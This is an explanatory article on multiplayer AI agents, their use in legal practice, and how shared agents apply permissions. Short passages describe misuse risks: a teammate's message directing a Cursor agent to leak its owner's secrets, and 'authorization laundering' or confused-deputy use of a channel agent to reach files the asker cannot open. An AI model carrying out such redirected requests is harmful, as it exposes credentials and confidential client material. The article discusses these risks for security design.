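# Multiplayer AI agents: how agents share a workspace, their use in legal practice, and the problems of acting together

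## What a multiplayer agent is

A multiplayer AI agent is an AI system that several people can instruct and watch in the same space, such as a team's chat channel, a shared document or the online deal room for the sale of a company. The term comes from video games, and contrasts with "single-player" AI, a private assistant that one person talks to. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offered multiplayer agents to businesses by the summer of 2026. Lawyers and their clients have started using them too, in shared spaces from legal software companies such as Harvey and Legora. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and loyalty and have to supervise whoever helps with the work, so a mix-up that would only embarrass a marketing team can put a lawyer in breach of duty.

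An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as search, file editing or messaging. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and need not be the person typing. When a junior lawyer asks the firm's agent to compare two drafts, the lawyer is the user and the firm is the principal. The user of a private assistant is usually also its principal, so the distinction rarely matters there. A shared workspace is a digital place, such as a channel, document, code repository or deal room, where several people and agents read and change the same things.

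### Four arrangements

People apply "multiplayer" to set-ups that differ in the number of users, in the number of agents, or in both.

The simplest case is one user with one agent. Anthropic's Claude Code, for programming, and Cowork, for research and drafting, both run on the user's own accounts, and nobody else sees the work, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*. In a course for teams, Anthropic compares this kind of AI to a super suit, which makes the wearer faster but doesn't give colleagues access to what the wearer learns.

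One user can also run many agents. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) that its staff now spend much more of their time handing tasks to many copies of Claude in parallel. Those copies may well interfere with each other's work, but they still have only one person to satisfy.

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched inside the messaging program Slack on 23 June 2026, lets many users share one agent. Everyone in a channel addresses the same Claude, and anyone can pick up the conversation where the last person left it. Anthropic says that its internal version creates 65% of its product team's code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, attributes the figure to Cat Wu, the company's head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, but describes it as the share of submitted code changes that the tool approves and incorporates. The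 two versions measure different things and both come from the company, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the shared agent does. OpenAI tried a lighter form of shared agent in a pilot that put several people and ChatGPT in one conversation, announced in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). As of 9 July 2026, OpenAI has closed the pilot to new groups, and it explains in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it wanted a simpler product.

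Last, many users may each have their own agent. Replit's *Build with teammates* describes how several people can work in one project on the programming platform. Each person starts separate planning threads with the platform's agent, and everyone's tasks appear on a common board. These people are normally colleagues with a common aim. The arrangement becomes much harder when the agents have different principals, who may use the same folder but have some different interests.

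What can go wrong depends on which of these arrangements is used. Ten agents working for one person will never receive contradictory orders from two bosses, whereas an agent that ten people share can repeat to one of them what another said in confidence. It can also be hard to say how many agents there are. The "one Claude" in a channel has one name and one set of accounts, but Anthropic runs every thread as a separate session, and sessions do not share their working state directly. Two threads in the same channel could therefore interfere with each other's work on a document, much as two agents would.

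### Two definitions, and products that fall between them

Companies that sell multiplayer agents have not agreed on a definition. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (24 June 2026) defines them as "AI models that work with many different humans at the same time". It adds that they have their own memory, skills and credentials and operate where work happens, which at Anthropic is Slack. Karayev's *Introducing the Multiplayer AI Manifesto* (8 September 2026) defines multiplayer AI by the session rather than the agent. AI is multiplayer when "teammates can participate in the same agent session", all with the same background information and access to the team's usual tools. In his example, when a software feature is under review, a colleague should be able to ask the agent that built it why it made a particular decision, and a product manager should be able to join with a new requirement.

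Karayev's definition doesn't specify whose credentials the agent uses. Cursor, a programming tool that runs agents in the cloud, has a setting called "team follow-ups" that, at its widest, lets any team member send further instructions to any colleague's agent. Colleagues can then join the same session, as Karayev describes, but the agent still runs on the secrets and credentials of the person who created it, so it fails Anthropic's test. Cursor warns administrators that a colleague's message could tell the agent to print those secrets to a log or send them to an outside address. A narrower setting allows team follow-ups only for agents created by a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. An administrator who chooses this setting in effect moves from Karayev's definition towards Anthropic's.

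OpenAI's workspace agents, which a company builds once and shares among its staff, come close to the converse. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder can give an agent an "agent-owned account", a shared connection that spares each user from signing in. But each person who runs the agent inside ChatGPT does so in their own conversation, and OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) states that the agent's memory in those runs is separate for each user. In a Slack channel, everyone can use the same agent, which keeps one memory for the channel. OpenAI also uses "multiplayer editing" in a different sense, to mean several colleagues maintaining the agent's instructions.

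| Product and setting | Can teammates join the same session? | Does the agent have its own credentials? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Cursor cloud agent created by a person, follow-ups open to all | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT workspace agent with an agent-owned account, run in ChatGPT | No | Yes |
| Claude Tag in a channel | Yes | Yes |

Both definitions come from sellers, and each fits its author's product. Karayev discloses that his company, Superconductor, builds a multiplayer workspace, and he concedes that no platform yet meets all his principles. His product is closer to Anthropic's position than his wording suggests, since Superconductor's *Overview* lists centralised keys and integrations for the whole team among its features. It seems best to call an agent multiplayer if several people can instruct and watch it, and to treat separate credentials as a further property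 that a careful organisation will usually want. A definition that required separate credentials would exclude the Cursor case, which is among the riskier ones.

### The parts of the agent

Anthropic's *How is a multiplayer agent different from traditional AI tools?* lists three parts of a multiplayer agent: an identity with its own credentials, shared memory, and shared context. Tools belong on the list too, because an agent without them can do little more than talk.

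Agent identity means the agent's own account and credentials, separate from those of any user. In Slack, Claude Tag posts as the Claude app; on GitHub, where programmers store and review code, its proposed changes carry the name of the Claude GitHub App; in other systems it works through service accounts. In a private message, however, the same Claude runs on the user's own account and the work goes out under the user's name, according to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*. A separate identity lets people write rules about the agent. GitHub (2026) lets administrators require an extra approval for any code change that its Copilot agent proposes from Microsoft Teams, so a repository that normally needs two approvals needs three for the agent's work. Such a rule could not single out the agent's changes if they carried the name of whoever asked for them.

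Shared memory is what an agent keeps from working with one person and can use when working with another. Claude Tag saves what it learns in public channels to a store it can use in every channel in the workspace. In a private channel, it can read that store but saves what it learns there separately. According to Anthropic, anyone in a channel can ask what the agent remembers about that channel and correct or remove entries.

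Context, as distinct from memory, is what the agent reads for the current task: the thread, the channel's history and the documents it can open. Some information never enters the workspace. Anthropic says that hallway conversations and private messages give an agent nothing to go on. If a partner and a client agree a new price by phone, the agent will keep using the old one until somebody writes down the change. Other information is in the workspace, but the agent doesn't read it. When someone calls Claude into the middle of a long thread, it receives at most 50 messages, counted from the start of the thread, so it may miss the most recent ones. A lawyer would normally expect it to receive the latest messages, because the last message in a negotiation tends to matter most.

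The tools are connections to outside systems, such as a document store or a database, and the ability to write and run code. Companies often add "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. Permissions determine what each agent can reach through its tools, and in Claude Tag an administrator sets them for each channel.

### One request from start to finish

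Anthropic illustrates how Claude Tag works with a short exchange in a channel of 19 people preparing a product launch. Jordan mentions @Claude and asks where the preparations stand and what is still open. The mention starts a session, and Anthropic's servers create a sandbox for the thread, which is an isolated, temporary computing environment. The agent then posts a checklist and updates it as it works.

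The agent reads fourteen open threads. It also needs the launch plan, which is in Google Drive, outside the sandbox. Requests to outside services pass through a checkpoint called Agent Proxy, which checks the destination against an administrator's rules. If a connection matches, the proxy attaches the credential to the outgoing request. If no rule allows the destination, the proxy blocks the request. Anthropic designed the proxy so that neither the model nor the sandbox receives the credential. The agent can therefore use the account but can't disclose the credential, though it can still disclose whatever it reads in the account.

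At 9:06 a colleague, Sam, replies in the thread and asks the agent to include last week's vendor quotes too. He does not need to mention @Claude, because anyone in the channel can steer a session once it is running. At 9:08 the agent reports that eight items are closed and three are open. The oldest open item is a venue contract waiting on the legal department. Each result comes with a link to the session's full record, including every use of a tool, and anyone in the channel can open it. When the thread goes quiet, the system discards the sandbox and any files that existed only there. The conversation and the memory remain, and a new reply starts the cycle again.

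Sam changed Jordan's task without asking Jordan. Nobody would mind this for a status summary, but the same mechanism would let one lawyer redirect a draft that another had commissioned, and the agent might have no way to determine which of them had the authority. Lawyers also have more reason than launch teams to care that editing or deleting a message does not change what the agent has already received. Someone who pastes a client's confidential paragraph into the wrong thread cannot withdraw it from the session by deleting the message.

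### Coordination

When several people and agents work on the same thing, someone has to manage how each piece of work affects the others. In *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), Malone and Crowston drew on computer science, economics, organisation theory and other fields to define coordination as the process of managing dependencies among activities. The definition is deliberately general and applies to software agents as readily as to office staff. Where activities don't depend on each other, coordination is unnecessary. If two agents are summarising unrelated contracts, for example, any messages they exchange are probably wasted.

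Malone and Crowston discuss several kinds of dependency, but a simpler grouping in P2P Foundation's *Coordination Theory* is enough for shared workspaces. It divides dependencies into sharing, flow and fit. In sharing, activities need the same resource, such as a machine, a budget or a file. In flow, one activity needs the output of another, so the steps have to happen in order. In fit, separate people make parts that have to fit together, as when different engineers design a car's engine and its body. *Coordination Theory* calls fit the least obvious of the three. It is also the easiest to miss during the work, since each part can look finished by itself.

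### An invented acquisition

Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy a smaller company. It hires a law firm and a tax adviser, and all three share a deal room that holds the smaller company's contracts, a list of issues and the draft purchase agreement. Each of the three has its own agent. The buyer's agent keeps the financial model that will be used to set the price. The law firm's agent reviews contracts and drafts the agreement, and the tax adviser's agent works out how best to structure the purchase. For the law firm, the whole acquisition is one matter, the legal term for a single piece of work for a client. Several people in each organisation instruct its agent, so the deal room combines two of the arrangements above: many users share each agent, and each party has its own.

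One of the contracts is a supply agreement with the smaller company's largest customer. It has a change-of-control clause, which lets the customer terminate if the company's ownership changes. Lawyers commonly look for these clauses in an acquisition, because a buyer who misses one may pay for revenue that the company loses soon after the sale.

The issues list is a shared resource. If the law firm's agent adds the clause while the buyer's agent is re-sorting the list by cost, whichever saves last could erase the other's change. The order of steps also matters, because the buyer's agent should not settle the price until the law firm's agent has found the clause and somebody has learned whether the customer will agree to stay.

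Problems of fit would be the hardest to see. For example, the tax adviser's agent might recommend buying the company's assets instead of its shares. The company would then keep its owners, so the clause might not apply, but the supply agreement would have to pass to the buyer, which may need the customer's consent under a different clause. If the law firm's agent is meanwhile drafting for a purchase of shares, the tax analysis and the agreement can each be correct and still describe different deals. Neither agent would find an error in its own work, because no file has been overwritten and no step has come out of order.

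## How lawyers and clients use shared AI workspaces

In the invented acquisition, the buyer, the law firm and the tax adviser each brought an agent to the same deal room. Most products sold to lawyers are simpler. One organisation hosts the space and supplies the AI, and the others join as guests who use the host's tools on the host's files. Other products have no shared agent, and each lawyer has a private agent that works on documents colleagues can also open.

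### Deal rooms for a firm and its client

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments, announced Shared Spaces in December 2025. According to Harvey's *Strengthen Firm and Client Relationships With Shared Spaces* (2025), a firm can open a space to its clients and to the clients' colleagues in other departments. People who don't subscribe to Harvey join with guest accounts. Matt Zerweck, Harvey's head of enterprise product, says in Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Shared Spaces for Collaboration + Raises $160m Extra* (2025) that whoever creates the space keeps ownership of what they share in it, and that the underlying data stays on the host's infrastructure.

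The host can share a Vault (a store of documents that people can question in ordinary language), review tables (which record the same facts about every document), and threads (conversations with the AI). Workflows are ready-made series of AI steps, for instance to draft the list of documents a buyer will request from a seller. Playbooks record a firm's negotiating positions so that the AI can propose contract changes in line with them. A client can run the firm's workflows and playbooks but can't see the prompts behind them, which Zerweck says can count as the firm's intellectual property.

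The approvals in Shared Spaces mostly concern access. At launch, an organisation could choose to require an administrator's approval before anyone shared material with outsiders. Harvey's *Collaborate with Confidence* goes further and promises that nothing reaches a collaborator unless administrators on both sides approve. The system logs every query, share and approval. These controls help keep documents from the wrong reader, but an administrator who admits a client to a Vault has not checked the answers the client will get from it. One of Harvey's examples is a library of investment fund terms, which clients can query directly to get answers "without a call". A lawyer presumably checked the library when the firm built it, but nobody at the firm has to read an answer before the client relies on it.

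Harvey and the trade press call all this multiplayer, which here seems to mean mainly that people share documents, tools and results. Because several people use the same AI on the same files, the arrangement comes closest to many users sharing one agent, but people run the workflows individually and on demand. Harvey doesn't describe anything like Sam's message in the product launch channel, which changed a task already under way.

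Legora, Harvey's closest rival, had announced a similar product, Portal, a month earlier. (The two companies follow each other closely. LawFuel's *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name* (2026) reported that they launched products with the same name a day apart in October 2026.) Clients don't need a Legora licence to enter Portal, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Legora Launches Client Collaboration Portal + AL Interview* (2025). Firms and clients can upload documents, work together on review tables, and write contracts in Legora's built-in editor. Here too, people share the files, which they can edit live as in an online word processor.

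Portal's question service is closer to a shared agent. A firm opens a large set of documents to a client, who can send in a question through Portal or by email, and the AI searches the documents and compiles an answer with references. The client can therefore start work that no lawyer at the firm asked for. Legora (2025) states that the firm's lawyers "can validate and refine" the answer, but doesn't say that they must. Firms can also put their own branding on Portal so that it feels like an extension of the firm (Saunders, *Legora announces new collaboration feature, Legora Portal*). A client could therefore receive an unchecked answer that looks like the firm's advice.

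### Legal requests in a team channel

Lawyers employed by a company do much of their work with colleagues who aren't lawyers. A salesperson who wants to know whether a customer's contract is acceptable, for example, asks the company's own lawyers first. Cecilia Ziniti, co-founder of the legal software company GC AI, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Feeds Demand for Shared Client, Outside Counsel Work Space* (2026) that she collaborates with business colleagues "30 times as much" as with outside law firms. She sells to legal departments, and the number is surely not literal, but she has a point that most of the collaboration is with business colleagues.

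Wordsmith, a start-up, puts an agent for such requests into Slack. According to Slack's account of Wordsmith's business, an employee posts a question or a contract in a channel, and the agent reads it, applies the company's playbook and returns a draft answer or a marked-up version. The agent can also search earlier Slack conversations and files for background. A lawyer then approves the draft, edits it or reassigns it to a colleague. The request, document, comments and decision all stay in one thread.

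This product is the best example in this section of many users sharing one agent. The employee and the lawyer use the same agent, and each can see what the other asked it. The employee can start the work, but the legal team decides what may leave the thread.

The legal team can also give up that control gradually. Wordsmith suggests that teams begin with human review and later decide which questions are ready for more automation. Once a lawyer has approved an answer, the agent can apply the same guidance to similar questions. Suppose a lawyer tells one salesperson that a low cap on the supplier's liability is fine because the contract is small. The agent might then give the same answer to a second salesperson with a much larger contract, and the lawyer may not know.

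Wordsmith can also act without a request, following regulators' news feeds and comparing each change with the company's policies. Elly Meenan, who works at Wordsmith, asks readers to "imagine" waking up to find that the agent has read a new law overnight and listed the next steps. Her example is hypothetical, and no named customer reports using the software this way.

### General products adapted for lawyers

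Anthropic released Claude for Legal on 12 May 2026. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* lists twelve plugins, each packaging the tasks of one kind of legal practice, and more than twenty connectors to systems that lawyers already use. One connector links Claude to Datasite, which hosts data rooms (secure online stores where a seller puts a company's documents for buyers to inspect). Claude can use it to set up folders, invite users, search the documents and track buyers' questions.

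Lawyers use the Claude for Legal plugins mainly in Cowork, which is private to each user. Each lawyer there works alone with one agent, or with many when Claude splits up a large review. Anthropic also offers Projects, which give the team on a matter a shared workspace where Claude keeps precedents and earlier drafts from one conversation to the next. The team shares only background material there, and a colleague still can't join a task in Cowork and redirect it.

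Some agents run on a schedule. The plugin for company lawyers includes a data-room watcher that checks weekly for new uploads, flags those in high-priority categories and reports what still has to happen before the deal can close. According to Anthropic's *Corporate Counsel Plugin*, every output is a draft for a lawyer to review, and the agent needs explicit confirmation before it files, sends or executes anything. Anthropic leaves professional responsibility with the lawyer. The plugins consist of text files, so these safeguards probably depend at least in part on the model following written instructions. An administrator could get a firmer guarantee by withholding the agent's permission to send.

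Microsoft followed on 15 October 2026 with Copilot for Legal, a set of more than twenty legal skills for its Copilot assistant. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* (Ambrogi, 2026) counts it as the fourth such launch in five months, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In Word, Copilot works out how to change a clause and enters the edit as an ordinary tracked change. For work across many files, emails and meetings, Microsoft has its own workspace, also called Cowork, where a lawyer can hand over a longer job, such as tracking deadlines across all of a company's contracts.

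IT之家's *微软发布法律版 Copilot*, a Chinese news report, explains that the user reviews the agent's edits one at a time and decides which to accept. This, too, is one user working with one agent. Colleagues who open the same Word file see the tracked changes, as they would see a human lawyer's.

The products also overlap. Anthropic offers a connector to Harvey, and Microsoft lists Harvey and Legora among the partners whose plugins work in Copilot. A lawyer might therefore access a Harvey Vault from Word without opening Harvey. The firm would then need to know which product's permissions and logs apply.

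### One due diligence review

Suppose the law firm in the invented acquisition keeps the smaller company's contracts in Box, a file-storage service the client can also access, and reviews them with Claude. Anthropic publishes instructions for this task that are detailed enough to follow from start to finish.

A lawyer starts the review by confirming which documents the agent will read, what it will look for and where the results will go. If there are more than 200 documents, the agent warns that the review will take a while and offers to begin with the more important ones. The lawyer then decides on the table's columns. In Anthropic's *tabular-review*, each column accepts only one type of answer, such as a date, a sum of money or a choice from a fixed list, so that an entry means the same thing in every row.

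Anthropic's sample table has five choices for change of control: a contract can not address it, require consent, require consent that the other party may not unreasonably withhold, end automatically, or require only notice. None of these fits the invented supply agreement, which lets the customer terminate. Under the instructions, the agent first tries the table on three to five documents, and the lawyer adds choices where the answers don't fit. But if the supply agreement isn't among those documents, the table used for the full review could still lack a choice for its clause.

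In the full review, separate sub-agents work in parallel, each reading one document from start to finish. For each column, the sub-agent returns an answer, the exact supporting text and its location. If it has no answer, it must say whether the clause is absent, the wording is unclear or a person has to decide. A blank cell would not distinguish a contract that doesn't mention assignment from one with an ambiguous assignment clause, and a deal team treats the two very differently.

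The agent then compares the answers down each column. If 195 contracts require consent and five seem freely transferable, it rechecks those five. It also reopens the documents for a random sample of at least 10% of the rows and compares each quotation with the original, character by character. If a quotation doesn't match, the cell goes back for human review and the column is checked more widely.

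This check should catch invented quotations, but it can't catch clauses that a sub-agent overlooked, because a cell marked "not present" has no quotation to compare. To find missed change-of-control clauses, somebody has to read contracts marked "not present", starting with those of the largest customers.

The finished table goes into a spreadsheet with a source attached to each answer. Each column of answers has a "Verified" column beside it, which the agent leaves blank for the reviewer. In its instructions, Anthropic describes every cell as a lead that needs verification. Two hundred contracts and fifteen columns of answers make 3,000 cells, so in practice a team will probably check some columns completely and sample the rest.

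Anthropic's *diligence-issue-extraction* covers the issues list as a separate step from the table. It searches a data room of perhaps 2,000 documents for the thirty or so that matter to the deal, writes up the problems in the firm's usual format and adds to the closing checklist any consents the buyer will need. The agent applies a threshold of importance and may leave low-value contracts unread. This saves time but assumes that a contract's price is a good guide to its risk, which would be wrong for a cheap software licence that the whole business relies on.

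Another skill prepares shorter versions for different readers. In Anthropic's *deal team summary*, the board gets the three to five most important issues, their effect on price or structure, and the decisions it has to make. The lawyer who signs off the issues list has to settle the legal interpretation, which depends on the structure of the deal. The change-of-control column matters most in a share purchase, and the assignment column matters most in an asset purchase. An agent can fill in both columns of the sample table correctly and still put the wrong one at the top of the list if nobody has recorded the tax adviser's recommendation on structure.

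Until the lawyer shares the results, this involves only one user with many agents. In Harvey, the firm and its client can instead upload the documents into a shared Vault, search for problems together and build the review table while both can see it. The client then sees entries that no lawyer has checked. A "Verified" column would be more useful in such a table than in a private one, because without it the client couldn't tell which findings had been checked.

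### Named users

PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, and its client IFS, a software company that regularly buys other businesses, have described their use of Shared Spaces in some detail. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government called PwC's use a pilot. Toby Popplewell, a partner in PwC's deals team, told Bloomberg Government that he aimed for a shared space for an acquisition that would contain documents on staff, tax and law, and a log of risks and issues that AI would keep up to date. PwC has also built its own tools for working with clients.

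Harvey describes the same partnership more confidently, saying the two companies have "deployed" Shared Spaces for their deals. IFS shares selected data with PwC at the start of a transaction, and PwC adds its research on the target company. PwC puts whole data rooms, often tens of thousands of documents, into a Vault, and its partner Russell Taylor uses the AI for a first pass. In one deal, the AI helped find out why customers were leaving, using details scattered across board reports and contracts. Taylor says being able to go back to the source document is critical because "it's our professional reputation on the line".

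In Harvey's *A New Era of Collaboration for Legal and Professional Services* (2026), Andrew Binstead, who runs acquisitions at IFS, welcomes being able to see outside advisers' analysis as it develops. He says that working with them used to involve "black boxes". Advisers may see a drawback, because a client who reads an unfinished analysis could act on a finding that the adviser later withdraws.

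PwC Australia has begun transcribing calls with sellers and outside experts and loading the transcripts into Vaults, according to Harvey's *How PwC Australia Uses AI in Live M&A Engagements*. The transcripts partly solve the problem that agents have no access to what people say outside the workspace. They also let everyone with access to them search for and quote passing remarks.

PwC has a stake in Harvey's success. PwC's *AI-powered deals* promotes a version of Harvey that PwC has adapted and offers to its clients. It reports that users have run one of this version's workflows more than 10,000 times, which shows activity but not how many deals were involved or whether clients and PwC staff ever worked on the same output.

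Dentsu, an advertising group with about 250 people in its legal and compliance department, uses Shared Spaces the other way round, with the client as host. Harvey's *How Dentsu’s Legal and Compliance Team Turned Pressure Into Strategic Advantage* describes how the department creates a Vault and shares it with its outside law firms, who work on the documents there instead of exchanging them by email. Harvey reports that 93% of Dentsu's lawyers use its software every week and save an estimated four to ten hours each. Those figures cover everything Dentsu does with Harvey, most of which needs no outside law firm, such as consolidating one outsourcing agreement with 112 amendments. Dentsu is also unusual, since Legal IT Insider's *Webinar replay* describes it as an early adopter in an industry still at the "foothills" of agentic AI.

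The other partners Harvey had named publicly were at an earlier stage in February 2026. Deutsche Telekom and its law firm Gleiss Lutz were "exploring" the product, as was the manufacturer Flex. King & Wood Mallesons and the insurer IAG spoke about how they would work together in the future.

| Product | Release | Reported use |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Harvey Shared Spaces | Early access from December 2025; general release expected in March 2026 | PwC pilot on acquisitions; regular use of Harvey at Dentsu, which shares Vaults with law firms |
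| Legora Portal | Announced in November 2025; general release planned for early 2026 | Design partners, including Linklaters, which tested concepts in typical deals |
| Wordsmith in Slack | On sale | Customers whom Slack does not name |
| Claude for Legal | Released in May 2026 | Freshfields, Quinn Emanuel, Holland & Knight and Crosby Legal use Claude on live work |
| Copilot for Legal | General release in October 2026, after a preview of its contract tool from April | Microsoft's own lawyers; Clyde & Co uses Copilot across the firm |

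The four firms in the Claude row come from Mondaq's *One Engine, Configured A Thousand Different Ways*. They confirmed that they use Claude, but this doesn't show that they use the new legal plugins. Of all these reports, Dentsu's comes closest to describing routine use of a space that a client shares with its law firms. *Harvey Sticks With Seat-Based Pricing Amid Usage Debate* (Lerner, 2026) reported that Harvey overhauled its product in August 2026, so some details of Shared Spaces may have changed since these users described them.

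### Evidence of benefit

Many lawyers now have access to AI. Relativity (2026), which sells litigation software, cites a 2025 survey by the International Legal Technology Association in which 68% of law firms, and 84% of the largest, used Microsoft Copilot. Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* (2026) cites a survey by FTI Consulting and Relativity in which 87% of heads of corporate legal departments said their teams used generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. A firm or department can count as a user in such surveys even if each of its lawyers uses AI individually.

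The vendors' customer numbers have the same limitation. They cover the whole platform and don't show how many customers have ever invited a client into a shared space. Harvey had about 1,500 customers in May 2026, according to its *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You* (2026). By September its co-founder was claiming more than 3,000, according to Ambrogi's *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026). Legora claimed over 400 when it announced Portal and more than 2,400 a year later, according to Move the Needle's *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026). A survey reported by the research company RSGI is more relevant. In it, 55% of in-house teams said that Harvey was helping them to reimagine how they work with their law firms. But Harvey calls this "our" report, so it may not be independent, and the survey result doesn't measure whether the work changed.

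Wordsmith makes the boldest claim about time saved. Slack reports that Wordsmith has seen customers cut contract review time by 85%. It doesn't give the number of customers, the kind of contract or how long reviews took before, and it isn't clear whether the time includes the lawyer's check. If a ten-hour review now takes an hour and a half, but a lawyer spends three more hours checking it, the saving is 55%. Aneesh Mehta, a lawyer at Microsoft, makes a more careful claim. He says that he uses Copilot to help with the first pass, and that a review that might initially take him an hour can often take several minutes.

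Microsoft, which has published more figures than most, reports that more than 1,800 people tried its Copilot contract tool in the six months after April 2026. They generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept about seven in ten. That is about 55 edits per person, or two a week. A single contract can easily need more than that, so many of these people were probably trying the tool out. The share of edits that lawyers kept is still useful because it reflects decisions by people with work to finish, but it leaves out clauses that should have changed and that the tool never flagged.

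In Microsoft's own evaluations, the edits scored above 90% for fluency, above 95% for conciseness and above 85% for relevance. None of these scores measures whether an edit is legally correct. Ambrogi points out that Microsoft released no results from an independent legal benchmark. Harvey says it tested its ready-made agents against benchmarks for accuracy and relevance, but its announcement includes no scores.

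These figures cover either one lawyer using one piece of software or a whole organisation's use of AI. None comes from a test in which several people or agents shared a workspace. An agent might find every change-of-control clause in a set of contracts when one lawyer instructs it, but miss some when the client adds a request halfway through or when two reviewers edit the same table. An evaluator could test this by giving the same data room to a single lawyer and to a firm and client working together, then comparing the clauses each missed and the unchecked findings the client relied on.

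## One agent serving several people: whose permissions and whose instructions

When a client adds a request halfway through a lawyer's review, the agent may need files that the lawyer never asked it to open. It may also have to choose whose instructions to follow if the client and lawyer want different things. Software can control access to the files by checking permissions before the agent opens anything. Conflicting instructions are harder to resolve because the agent needs to know who has the right to decide, and the workspace often has no record of that.

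### Three permission rules

Let U be the set of actions that the person asking may take, such as opening a folder or editing a list. Let A be the set of actions that the agent may take with its own accounts in the channel where the person asks. A shared agent can follow one of three rules:

- U: the agent may do whatever the person asking may do.
- A: the agent may do whatever its own accounts allow in that channel, whoever asks.
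- U ∩ A: the agent may do only what both sets contain.

In the invented acquisition, the law firm runs its agent in a private channel for the matter. A trainee in the channel can open the contracts, edit the issues list and read her own email, but she can't open the buyer's financial model. The agent's accounts let it read the contracts and the model and edit the issues list. She asks it to add the supply agreement's change-of-control clause to the list, along with the revenue at stake and any comments on the clause that the tax adviser has emailed her.

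| Rule | Supply agreement | Financial model | Trainee's inbox |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| U | Opens | Blocked | Opens |
| A | Opens | Opens | Blocked |
| U ∩ A | Opens | Blocked | Blocked |

Under U, the agent leaves out the revenue but writes up the clause and the adviser's comments, which copies part of a private inbox onto a list that everyone in the deal room can read. Under A, the entry includes the revenue, so the trainee learns a figure from a file she can't open. Under U ∩ A, the most cautious option, she gets only the clause and will probably ask a partner for the revenue to finish the entry.

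U also changes whenever a different person speaks. If the partner replies in the trainee's thread, the agent could use either person's rights, and the trainee's limits may stop applying partway through the task.

### How Claude Tag applies the agent's own rights

Claude Tag follows the A rule in channels and the U rule in private messages. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains how an administrator sets the limits of A.

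The administrator first defines a default identity for the whole workspace, including its connections, code repositories, skills and standing instructions. Every channel inherits this default. Public channels share one identity, while each private channel gets its own. The administrator can override the default for a particular channel. For example, the agent might have a read-only key to the company's data warehouse in a general channel, and a key that can also write to it in the data team's private channel. A law firm could similarly connect each matter's private channel only to that matter's folder.

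Agent Proxy, which attached the credential for Jordan's launch plan, allows a little more access than that example suggested. According to Anthropic, a new set-up can reach a published list of software sites before an administrator configures anything. Web searches don't go through the proxy, so the agent can quote a page it found by searching even if the proxy would stop it from opening the link.

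Anthropic states that Claude Tag records every scheduled routine, every change to memory and every network call made with the agent's credentials. Because the agent has its own accounts, its actions also appear in the logs of the systems it uses. But those logs show the agent's account, and Anthropic's documentation on auditing states that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked". If the trainee's question leads Claude to open the financial model, the storage system will record that Claude opened it. The firm would have to trace the action back to the conversation to find out that she asked.

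Revoking an agent's identity ends its access everywhere that identity was used, which is much quicker than checking dozens of personal accounts. The access continues until someone revokes it. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* objects to this "standing privilege" and recommends credentials that expire at the end of each task. Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* describes a channel that people stop using once a feature ships, while the agent keeps its access and everyone remains a member. A law firm would have the same problem when a matter closes, so revoking the agent's identity belongs on the closing checklist.

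### The argument for this rule, and the objection

Anthropic gives two reasons for not relying on U in a channel. Agents increasingly schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. And when three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, no one person's permissions would be the right choice every time. Under the A rule, the agent never holds a member's personal credentials, so nobody can use the channel to reach a colleague's private documents. Administrators can also predict what the agent can do, because its permissions don't depend on who asks.

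These are good reasons to reject U by itself, but weaker reasons to reject U ∩ A, which would also keep the trainee's inbox closed. Claude Tag already records who set up a scheduled task, so the task could run within that person's rights. It would then stop working when that person left the firm or lost access, which is a nuisance, though some firms would prefer it.

The main objection to the A rule is the case of the trainee and the financial model. Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow Claude to. Akto, which sells security software, calls this "authorization laundering" and gives the example of a product manager who gets the agent to undo a software release that she couldn't undo herself. Security engineers call it the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf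 of a user who doesn't have that authority.

In practice, channel membership becomes a form of access control, or as Oasis Security puts it, "A Slack invite is now an access grant." Tenable, another security company, points to Anthropic's own warning about public channels, which in most Slack workspaces anyone can join. Whatever an administrator connects to such a channel is available, through the agent, to anyone who joins. All four of these critics sell security or identity products, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger, but their account of the permissions matches Anthropic's own.

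### Replies to the objection

Anthropic's first reply is that administrators can limit each channel's agent to what the least-privileged member may do. Suppose the channel has n members with rights U₁ to Uₙ. The advice amounts to choosing A so that it lies inside every one of those sets:

A ⊆ U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ

Then U ∩ A equals A for every member, so it no longer matters which of these two rules the agent follows. This choice also prevents a leak that U ∩ A allows, because U ∩ A checks the asker's rights but not those of everyone who can read the answer. If the partner, who may open the financial model, asks for the revenue, U ∩ A permits it, and the agent posts the figure in a channel where the trainee can read it.

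But each new member can reduce what the agent may do. There may be no one least-privileged member. If the trainee can't open the financial model and a visiting tax adviser can't open the employment contracts, the agent must lose access to both. A team can avoid this by keeping channels small and putting the financial model in a separate channel for partners, but the agent there won't see the trainee's thread. Somebody also has to revise A when people join, and Slack makes it easy to add a person without thinking about the agent.

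Anthropic's Enterprise plan also lets administrators decide by role who can call on Claude. A firm could stop the trainee from tagging Claude while leaving her in the channel, but she would still see its answers to other people's questions.

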